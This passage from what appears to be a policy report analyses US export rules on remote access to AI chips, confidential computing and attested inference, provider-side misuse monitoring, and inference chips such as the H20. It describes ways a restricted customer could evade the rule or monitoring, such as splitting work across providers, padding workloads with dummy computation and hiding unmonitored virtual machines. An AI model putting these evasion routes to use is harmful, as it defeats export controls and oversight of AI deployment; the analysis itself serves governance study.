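A chatbot for the whole Chinese public would need more computing than the rule allows without a licence. But BIS says it wants to keep restricted companies from training or running models that could help with cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development, and such work doesn't need millions of users. A group of hackers that kept 64 conversations going around the clock would occupy a single server, about 1% of the allowance.

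The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are used. A restricted customer can run 757 H100s all year (6.6 million chip-hours) without needing a licence, but would need one to rent 800 for a weekend (38,400 chip-hours).

Splitting the work is another way to stay below the limit. BIS counts computing at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings. A customer could instead try to split the work among ten unrelated providers. This would be hard for a training run on 7,500 chips, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but copies of a finished model need no such exchange. A company in Shanghai could rent 750 chips from each provider and send every request to whichever has a free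 server. BIS might argue that the customer's own software links the sites, but none of the ten providers would necessarily know that the other nine were involved.

TPP offers no way to divide a chip among customers who use it at the same time. A company in Singapore that runs a chatbot may answer a Beijing bank's questions on the same chips, and in the same batch, as those of 300 other customers. If BIS counted the whole cluster, a single Chinese customer would bring any service with 758 H100s under the licence requirement. If it counted the bank's share of the tokens, hardly any chatbot customer would ever reach the threshold.

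The rule can limit how many people a Chinese company serves from abroad with American chips, but it barely limits what one user can do with the company's model.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS had held for nearly twenty years that export law did not cover cloud computing. It had advised that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

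The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a companion bill, but the legislation has not become law, and BIS issued its rule without the new power. WilmerHale note that the bureau had argued for the Act, which suggests that it believed it needed that power.

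BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". Section 744.24 is written as a condition on hardware, and the United States already makes some exports depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. That argument is fairly strong for a server maker that has yet to ship. It is weaker for the Osaka company, which already has its chips and is only signing a contract with a new customer. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, where WilmerHale finds that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would exempt a data centre from.

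The bureau has also reinterpreted the 2023 control. It now says that chips were always "for" a restricted company if that company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing. This test has no minimum size. A data centre with 100 H100s that rented 60 of them to a Chinese company in 2024 was far below 12 million TPP, but under this reading its supplier may have broken the law. BIS encourages companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and companies that relied on the older advice have good reason to dispute them.

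The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

For now, a data centre that needs more American chips will probably comply even if its lawyers doubt the bureau's authority. A court ruling or a new Act would matter more to operators that already have all the chips they want.

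### What a provider learns without reading anything

Cloud companies' billing records already contain most of the information needed to apply the threshold, since a customer's TPP is its number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each chip. Invoices also show who paid, though the payer may be a reseller with its own customers.

Together with the network records, they allow a provider to infer a good deal about the type of work. For example, two customers might have 512 chips each. The first customer's chips run at an almost constant load for six weeks, exchange large amounts of data with one another every few seconds and send little to the internet. The second customer's chips work in 64 separate groups of eight, with a load that rises in the morning and falls at night, and send small messages to thousands of addresses. The provider would reasonably guess that the first customer is training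 a model and the second is serving users.

Other workloads are harder to classify as training or inference. A company that uses a finished model to summarise ten million documents overnight is doing inference, but its chips are fully loaded and it has no visible users. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks, is a kind of training, but it spends much of its time generating answers, so it can look like a chatbot on the memory counters.

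If training is rare, a classifier with the 95% accuracy that Ansari's hardware study reports for detecting AI training could raise mostly false alarms, even in cooperative data centres. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs. It would catch 19 of the 20 training runs but also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only 28% of its 68 alarms would be correct. An inspector could accept that rate if an alarm only led to a phone call, but it would be a poor basis for cutting off a customer.

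The distinction these classifiers draw between training and running a model also matters little for section 744.24, which treats both alike. BIS would need to know whose model is running and for whom, or whether a supposed recommender system is really writing text. A customer could also mislead the provider by running pointless calculations during quiet hours or putting artificial traffic on the network, though this would waste some computing.

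Power data are weaker still, because a site's electricity meter records total use and does not show which tenant used what. The 752 chips in the largest H100 fleet below the threshold draw about 526 kilowatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling might double that to roughly a megawatt. BIS guidance to exporters in May 2025 singled out data centres above 10 megawatts, so the whole fleet could use about a tenth of the power of the smallest such site. Malaysia's disclosure requirement will not reveal a Chinese tenant, but it may reveal a hall that draws far more power than its declared chips should need, which could be a reason to inspect it.

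### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

Microsoft has already withdrawn service from a customer based on its own business records. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

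Smith wrote that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft's reviewers had examined the company's own records, among them financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

The case shows that a provider can act against a powerful customer without opening the customer's files. But Microsoft did not discover the problem from the records alone. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it had announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Journalists supplied the missing information about what the stored data were and why the unit wanted them. Microsoft could then recognise a large storage bill in the Netherlands as evidence. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved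 its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. A customer may therefore be able to continue its work elsewhere after a provider ends its service.

### Which deployers the checks can reach

Ansari's *Beyond Training* found a commercial basis for 15 of its 20 ways to govern inference, but rated none as adequate against a state deployer. The ratings are one author's judgements, with only a small check by a second rater, so the exact count deserves less weight than the pattern. A commercial basis is also a modest standard. Billing systems have worked for decades, but cloud companies designed them for customers who want an accurate invoice, not to expose customers who hide behind shell companies.

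The finding about states is easier to accept because it follows from how customer checks work. They depend on a provider that is separate from the customer and has something to lose by lying. A games company that rents computing in Osaka deals with such a provider, but a government that runs its own data centre is both provider and customer, and keeps the records itself. Section 744.24 can make it harder for that government to buy more American chips if the supplier finds out what they are for, but it gives no one a way to monitor the servers already running.

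### The privacy cost of ownership checks

Supporters of customer checks can fairly reply to privacy objections that the checks don't require anyone to read prompts. A data centre can find out who owns a chatbot company and how many chips it rents without seeing the medical file that a law firm's employee submits to the chatbot.

The checks do expose the people who own the customers. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an earlier plan for customer checks at cloud companies, defined a beneficial owner as an individual, since every chain of ownership ends with people. A data centre that wants to rule out control from a restricted country has to collect the names of its customers' shareholders and find out where they live. It has to do this even for small customers, because their computing may count towards the same total. Some providers may turn away a start-up with one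 investor in Shenzhen to avoid the paperwork, even when it would rent only eight chips.

Companies between the data centre and the end user may also have to disclose or collect information about their own customers. The Singapore start-up has to tell its data centre that it works for a bank in Beijing, which may be confidential. If the chatbot company provides models to other businesses, it has to find out whether the law firm has a parent in a restricted country. Katten advises data centres to obtain statements about what customers will use the computing for, and to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts. An auditor verifying such a statement may need to look at the customer's software or logs, and the assurance that nobody reads content then depends on the contract's wording.

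The data centre then passes information to its supplier, and to BIS on request. A European provider may have to justify that transfer under EU data-protection law. It may also dislike giving details of its customers to a server maker that also supplies its competitors.

Some of this exposure is avoidable. The rule requires "sufficient information" about the data centre's checks, which need not mean a full customer list. An independent auditor could examine the customer names in Osaka and certify to the server maker only restricted companies' total computing, for example 7.9 million TPP. BIS has not announced whether it would accept such a certificate. As long as suppliers risk a presumption of guilty knowledge, they have an incentive to ask for more information than they need.

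## Confidential computing: proving what software runs without seeing the data

A regulator can learn from customer checks who rents a chip, but not what runs on it. An auditor would normally find that out by going through the operator's software and logs, and the logs may contain private data, such as a law firm's medical file. Confidential computing permits a narrower check, in which the chip certifies which software it has loaded while the data being processed stay out of the operator's reach. A user could use this to check that a service doesn't store her prompts, and a regulator could use it to check that the service runs every prompt through a safety filter.

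A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the prompt. But such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). At a 1,000-fold slowdown, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours. Companies that want private inference at a usable speed have therefore turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves.

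### An attested request, step by step

Suppose the law firm's chatbot runs on a rented server with an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The cloud company that owns the server divides it into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory with a key that it generates and no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates the memory but can read only encrypted data from it.

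The process begins with secure boot, in which each program in the start-up chain can block the next one from loading unless it has a valid signature. This keeps out unsigned software, but it doesn't show a remote user which of many signed versions is running.

The processor therefore also measures what it loads. It keeps a running value in a protected register and updates it for every component:

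new value = hash(old value, hash(component))

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a program cannot erase the record of what loaded earlier.

The accelerator must be checked separately because it has its own memory and firmware. A start-up program in the confidential virtual machine requests the H100's signed report, checks it and sets up an encrypted link between the processor and the H100. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, has its start-up program add the result to the processor's report so that a single report covers both chips.

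The employee's chat program can now request an attestation, sending a random number as usual. The confidential virtual machine creates a new public and private key, and the processor includes a fingerprint of the public key in the signed report. The chat program checks the signature and the random number. It also checks that the firmware has no known security holes and that the measurements match those of software that the user or an auditor has approved.

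If all the checks pass, the chat program uses the public key to agree on a session key with the confidential virtual machine. It then encrypts the medical file with the session key and sends it. The report has to include the public key's fingerprint because otherwise the operator could pass on a genuine report from a machine running the expected software, substitute its own public key and read the file.

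The front-end server forwards the file without reading it. The confidential virtual machine decrypts it and passes it over the encrypted link to the H100, and the answer goes back the same way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) stresses that neither the private data nor a proprietary model becomes readable until attestation has succeeded. A model's owner can use the same check before releasing the weights to someone else's server.

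Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has sold a service of this kind since 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, paired with Nvidia GPUs. Cohere registers the expected measurements with an Intel service, which compares them with a machine's actual measurements when it starts. A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification takes place for every request or only at start-up. Verification for every request would show the employee that her own prompt reached an approved machine, whereas with verification only at start-up she would have to trust Cohere to send it to one.

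### More than one chip

A trillion-weight model needs a server with eight H200s, so the protected area has to include all eight and the links between them. Those links carry far more data than the processor sends to a GPU. A 10,000-token medical file is only about 40 kilobytes when the processor sends it to a GPU, and encrypting it takes almost no time. But if the model has 60 layers, and the GPUs exchange 7,000 two-byte numbers per token twice in each layer, they exchange about 1.7 MB per token, or 108 MB each time the server generates one token in each of 64 conversations.

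The H200's direct links, at 900 gigabytes per second, would carry this data in about 0.1 milliseconds. Sending it through the processor for encryption, at 50 gigabytes per second, would take about 2 milliseconds. Each step in the earlier H200 example took about 29 milliseconds, so the detour would slow the service by roughly 7%. To avoid this delay, the GPUs need to protect their direct links at full speed. Nvidia has built such protection into its newer generations, and it advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, as offering confidential computing throughout.

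Real services may slow down more than this calculation suggests. Gloria Z expects a "privacy premium" because engineers have optimised inference software for speed rather than verification. However, Cohere charges nothing extra for the encrypted version. This is only weak evidence that the slowdown is small, because a company may accept a loss to win cautious customers.

### What the signature covers

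A valid report proves that a genuine chip started with a particular set of software. If the report includes the session's public key, it also proves that the user is connected to that chip. It doesn't prove that the software keeps the user's data private, because a program that forwarded every prompt to an advertiser would produce an equally valid report.

Gloria Z gives an example in which a user's prompts leave an enclave even though nobody does anything wrong. The user runs an AI agent in an Amazon enclave and uses attestation to confirm that it is running exactly her software. The agent relies on Anthropic's Claude model, so it sends her prompts to Anthropic's servers, where the attestation doesn't protect them.

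When a company rather than the user wrote the software, somebody has to read its source code. Reading it helps only if the published code produced the program with that fingerprint. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anybody can compile the source and get an identical file. Most software doesn't compile that consistently, so a common substitute is to have an outside service such as GitHub compile it and sign the result. The user then has to trust that service too.

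Measurements can also be incomplete. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. If a setting that turns on prompt storage isn't measured, the server reports the same fingerprint whether or not it stores prompts. The fingerprint also describes the software at launch, so an intruder who took over the operating system a week later could change its behaviour without changing the record.

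Attestation cannot prove that a company isn't running other software on machines it hasn't disclosed. A company could show an inspector a valid report from every server the inspector knows about while running the same model without a safety filter in another building.

### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple, Google and Meta already use confidential computing for AI features in their own products, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Google's Private AI Compute does the same for some features on its phones, using Google's TPUs.

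Apple and Google differ most in what outsiders can inspect. Apple publishes its server software and enters every version in a public log, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there. Security researchers can analyze the software without Apple's permission. To spy on one user with a special version, Apple would have to enter that version in the log, where others might notice it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar system for ordinary servers, treats Apple's design as the state of the art. It finds Google's assurances difficult to verify because the software is closed-source and Google doesn't provide the compiled program either. Outsiders have to rely on Google's description and on any reviewers it chooses to admit.

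Users of both systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out. The network operators run relays that hide a user's internet address. Without a relay, the company could recognise a particular user and send her requests to a server it had tampered with.

The hardware manufacturer matters most. Gloria Z explains that anybody who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports about any software, even without having such a chip. Apple makes the chips for its private cloud and also runs the service, so its certificate offers little assurance to a user who distrusts Apple. Cohere would need help from Intel or AMD, and from Nvidia, to forge a report about its servers. Apple is more open about its software, but Cohere better separates the company that runs the machines from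 the companies that vouch for them.

### Which model providers offer it

Confidential computing was slower to reach the APIs through which businesses buy access to models. Ansari reviewed documentation collected on 22 May 2026 and found no attested inference in the model APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock. Google and Amazon rented out enclaves, but customers had to install their own software in them. Ansari concluded that providers did not offer attested inference because of product decisions rather than missing technology.

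OpenAI has since begun to change this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 25 November that a small group of business customers was testing Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested enclaves. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and hasn't given a date for general release. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical design or the price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report. The project's leader said OpenAI was still acquiring confidential-computing capacity. Ansari's conclusion therefore needs a small correction, since a provider that has decided to offer the service may still lack enough suitable machines.

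Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google Cloud started offering OpenAI's models to selected customers in October and plans to add confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a design study with the security company Pattern Labs, considers both accelerators with built-in protection and extending a processor's enclave to accelerators that lack it. *OpenPcc* notes that the study remains a high-level overview, without an implementation that others could deploy.

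Smaller companies were the first to offer attested inference, mostly with open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference*, a sales page, offers a common verification format for several of them, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI. It puts Phala's traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter at 648,000 tokens a day in November 2026. The H200 fleet in the earlier example, the largest below the US threshold for remote access, would generate that many in about three seconds. Attested inference is thus available to anyone content with an open-weight model, but the largest providers have only just begun to deploy it.

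### Hidden prompts and hidden abuse

Confidential computing that prevents OpenAI's staff from reading a law firm's medical file also prevents them from reading a hacker's prompts. An automatic filter can still run inside the enclave and refuse requests, but deployers lose other checks, such as comparing requests over several weeks or having an experienced employee review a doubtful case. They may also miss new kinds of misuse, because a filter detects only what its makers designed it to detect.

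The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. One request might be about which software a hospital uses, and another, two days later, about how that software handles passwords. A filter that keeps no record of a request after it is answered will miss the connection.

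Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton then restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Customers with valuable secrets evidently saw a month of storage at the provider as a serious drawback.

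In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for customers whose prompts it promises not to retain. The customer stores the conversations on its own systems, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the account on that basis, and the customer can appeal by sharing more information.

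This preserves the memory that single-request filters lack, but appeals look difficult. A security company that tests hospitals' defences with their permission may trigger the same alert as a criminal. OpenAI's reviewer would see something like "cyber, high" and have to wait for the customer's explanation. A dishonest customer could send an edited conversation. To detect this, OpenAI could have the software record a hash of each conversation as it takes place, since an edited copy would have a different hash. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had not explained how it would deal with false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

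The rule that staff see no content has one exception. US law obliges OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images that its software flags and has people review them. The exception shows that the privacy of this system depends on what the software does with readable data, and OpenAI could add another exception in a later version. Its August preview offered customers no attestation that would let them detect such a change. Private Inference could provide one if the safety software also runs in an attested enclave, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it does.

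Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep conversations in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and send warnings directly to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). A test version was open to business customers by late November, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Sending warnings to the customer works well for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee, but is of little use if the customer is the hacker.

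### A proposal for attested checks

Gloria Z wants to use these commercial products for regulation. She wrote her proposal as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, but it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's position. She objects to the idea that people must give up their privacy for safety. She proposes regulating how software handles data instead, so that nobody has to collect the data.

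Under her scheme, a deployer would run its model in an enclave together with a checking program, and the attestation would cover both. The program would send every prompt through safety classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise misuse. It would pass suspicious conversations to another private system, which would decide how to handle them under its own privacy rules. It would also record how much computing each request took and regularly add a summary to a public log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Users could meet an age limit without giving their names by presenting a cryptographic proof from an outside identity service that they are old enough. An auditor would check the program and the attestation without seeing any user's prompts.

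Whoever writes the rules has a great deal of power. A deployer that doesn't want to refuse customers could set its classifier to flag almost nothing, and a government could add a rule that flags criticism of its ministers. In both cases, the attestation would correctly confirm that the specified classifier was running. Gloria Z notes that auditors could use the same method to verify that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. That would require the government to let outsiders see the rules, and the governments most inclined to such surveillance are the least likely to do so.

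The rules also determine what leaves the enclave. If an alert contains one of 16 categories and one of four levels of severity, it has 64 possible values and carries at most 6 bits of information. A medical file of 40 kilobytes contains 320,000 bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from a few alerts. But a single bit can do harm. If the rule flagged every prompt that mentions an abortion, an alert from the law firm's account would reveal the fact the client most wanted to hide. Limiting the size of alerts is therefore not enough, and somebody independent has to examine what triggers them.

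Gloria Z thinks that, ideally, anybody could do this audit with public information. She suggests that the audit might still be useful if a model's weights stayed secret, much as one can check a method of multiplication without knowing the numbers. This is plausible for the main model's weights, but not for a safety classifier's, because those determine which prompts it flags. Yet if the deployer published the classifier's weights, attackers could test prompts on their own computers until some got through. The likely compromise is that the deployer publishes the surrounding code and the classifier's fingerprint, and a few appointed auditors test the classifier itself. Users would then have to trust those auditors, which is still better than trusting the deployer alone.

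Auditors would have to review every software update, because each one changes the measurements. A deployer that updates weekly would give them 52 versions a year. When researchers discover a security flaw in the chips' firmware, auditors should immediately stop accepting reports from the older version, even if that takes a popular service offline. Gloria Z worries about complacency and suspects that an attacker would look first for neglected updates and checks.

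She considers the remaining gap more serious. The hypervisor can start another virtual machine that runs a different model or leaves out the checks, and the attested one cannot detect it. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of this capacity. The 100 hidden GPUs would take 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, a training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Unmonitored inference could start much sooner. If the GPUs were H200s, they could fill 12 servers, each holding its own copy of a trillion-weight model.

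To close this gap, an auditor would have to account for all the computing in the building. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with power and network measurements, and making sudden demands that a GPU can meet only if the declared weights are already in its memory. An auditor could also replay a sample of the work. The chips' performance counters would also help, but they can leak secrets from an enclave, so using them would sacrifice some of the users' privacy. She thinks there is no settled design for complete accounting.

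Even with this gap, the proposal is fairly convincing when applied to a commercial provider. A large AI company that hid a second, unfiltered service would need employees to run it and customers to use it, and any of them might reveal it. The scheme also reduces the loss of privacy from monitoring, provided outsiders can see the rules.

### When the owner is the suspect

The argument so far assumes that the operator might tamper with software but not with hardware. Researchers with physical access to the machines have undermined the attestation of current TEEs. Chip makers do not promise protection against such attacks. They designed TEEs mainly to resist hostile software, and they rely on data-centre operators to keep intruders away from the machines.

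That position is reasonable when the law firm rents from a large cloud company. The firm mainly fears a curious administrator or an outside hacker, and the cloud company has good commercial reasons to keep both away from the hardware, which locked cages and cameras help it to do. The position is not reasonable when the hardware's owner is the suspect, because the owner has the keys to the cages and controls the cameras. Such owners include a smuggler whose chips report their location and a government that runs its own data centre under a treaty. Ansari tests attested inference against twelve combinations of adversary and capability, and rates it adequate in two, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one. The other three don't apply.

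A state may also have influence over the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector in a Texan data centre would have to trust that none of them had certified a false key for the US government. An American inspector in Shanghai would have the same doubt about reports from Huawei's chips. Gloria Z thinks treaty partners probably couldn't accept relying only on manufacturers from the inspected country, and she calls the manufacturers' control of the keys the biggest open question. She has some hope for security chips with published designs, such as OpenTitan, which Google's Chromebooks already use. Both sides can search a published design for back doors, but neither can easily confirm that the factory followed it.

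In his hardware study, Ansari proposes a more modest standard. An attack by a state on governance hardware would have to leave traces, but the hardware would not have to withstand every attack. The seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency work in much the same way. Inspectors could seal a rack of attested servers and return at unpredictable times to check the seals. The owner could still break in, but would risk discovery at the next visit. This makes attestation useful again for the machines that inspectors know about, but it requires regular visits by foreigners to sensitive sites. A state that refuses such visits would need a form of verification that doesn't depend on a chip both sides trust.

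## Inference chips: the H20, Groq's processors and chips with a model built in

A chip's design limits what its owner can do with it, whether or not anyone trusts the reports it signs. If deployers needed chips that could only run trained models, a government could restrict the sale of those chips, and an inspector who found a hall full of them would know the hall was for running models. Chipmakers already sell several kinds of inference chip. Nvidia's H20 is an ordinary GPU with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Groq's processors hold a model in small memories spread over hundreds of chips, and Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the model into the chip.

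### The H20: less arithmetic, more memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. That is about half the 4,800 at which heading 3A090.a covers a chip regardless of its other features, and just under the 2,400 at which the control list starts to cover weaker data-centre chips.

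Nvidia did not cut the memory. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, lists 96 GB with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, whereas the H100 has 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes per second. Since decode has to read all the weights for every token, the bandwidth sets a ceiling on the speed of a single conversation:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth limits a 70 GB model to 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second on the H100 and 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 on the H20. The H20's limit is 19% higher, although the chip does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second. Somala and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, both say the H20 is 20% faster at inference, and its higher bandwidth accounts for nearly all of that lead.

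The H20's lead over the H100 can be much larger when a chip serves several users at once. Once the model is loaded, the H100 has 10 GB left for key-value caches and the H20 has 26 GB. If each conversation needs 2 GB, the H100 can hold five conversations and the H20 thirteen. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, so the H20 generates about 540 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 210. The lead is unusually large in this example because the model only just fits on one H100. If eight chips share one copy of the model, the H20's lead falls to about 22%.

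The H100 has an advantage over the H20 when prompts are long. A 10,000-token medical file takes at least 0.7 seconds to process on the H100 and 4.7 seconds on the H20. A 500-token summary then takes 10.4 seconds on the H100 and 8.8 on the H20, so the H100 finishes about two seconds earlier overall. On these figures, the H20 is faster only when the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

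Software can also change which chip is better. Multi-head latent attention, a method developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90%, according to Somala. If each conversation's cache took up 0.2 GB instead of 2 GB, an eight-chip server could hold so many conversations that arithmetic speed would limit its output. At peak speeds, eight H100s would then produce more than six times as many tokens as eight H20s.

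"Inference chip" is therefore a loose description of the H20. Its owner can also train models on it, though slowly, and the Institute for Progress thinks that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. An inspector who found 5,000 H20s in a data hall could not conclude that they were used only for inference.

### How US rules came to count memory bandwidth

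The United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor, before it restricted the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the memory controls in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). As the Institute for Progress pointed out, these controls applied to HBM sold on its own but not to HBM that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore sell Tencent an H20 containing the same kind of memory that it could not freely sell to Huawei separately.

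The institute proposed that BIS either restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence by itself, or add memory bandwidth to the measures used to decide whether a chip needs a licence. The first option would reuse existing definitions, and the second would make the threshold easier to adjust. Somala's figures suggest that a bandwidth threshold would also become outdated more slowly. He estimates that chips' arithmetic speed triples every two years, while memory bandwidth and capacity grow by a factor of about 1.6.

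On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based there. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a stock-market filing by NVIDIA (2025). Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, according to a results statement from NVIDIA (2025).

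The government's official reason, which had little to do with deployment, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. An older rule already prohibited that use. The Institute for Progress had made the same argument about orders for 1.3 million H20s from three Chinese companies. It calculated that, to comply with the older rule, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to believe that a company would build hundreds of small sites only to satisfy an American rule.

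The restriction soon loosened. In late July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM is made of it. The H20 is well below both limits. The more powerful H200 is also below them, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

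BIS attached conditions beyond the chips' specifications. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment and confirm the chips' arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth. The buyer must control who can rent the chips for training or inference, and the exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users in China, Russia and six other countries. Total exports of a chip model to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. According to Lawfare, the United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips.

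In the January rule, bandwidth only affects how BIS judges an application. Some members of Congress want it to determine which chips the law covers. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, classed a chip as advanced if its DRAM bandwidth exceeded 1,400 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, followed it with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says would write the January rule's controls into law. Under the text from the U.S. Congress, a chip can be covered if it has a TPP of 4,800 or a DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 uses the same DRAM figure and also covers chips with an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second, or a combined memory and interconnect bandwidth of 1,700.

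A chip that meets any one of these criteria falls under the definition, so Nvidia could not avoid it for the H20 by reducing its arithmetic performance. The H20 has almost three times the memory bandwidth needed to qualify.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also sets its threshold by arithmetic performance alone. Section 744.24 applies to chips under headings 3A090 and 4A090, except separately sold HBM, according to the National Law Review. The Institute for Progress placed the H20 under other headings, 3A991 or 4A994. If BIS still classifies it that way, a Malaysian data centre could rent any number of H20s to a company in Shanghai without triggering the section. Even if BIS counted H20s, 5,067 of them would fit below the threshold of 12 million TPP. Together they would have eight times the memory and bandwidth of the 757 H100s that fit below it.

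### Groq: one model on hundreds of chips

Groq, a Californian company, designed its processors for inference. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq keeps the weights in SRAM, memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, rather than in separate memory chips. The weights travel only a tiny distance, and Groq gives the bandwidth of its first chip as 80 terabytes per second, twenty times the H20's.

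SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each of these chips holds only 230 MB. Storing a 70 GB model takes about 300 chips (70,000 ÷ 230). Once conversations start, a 2 GB key-value cache takes nine more. Each chip stores a small part of the model, runs that part and passes the result on.

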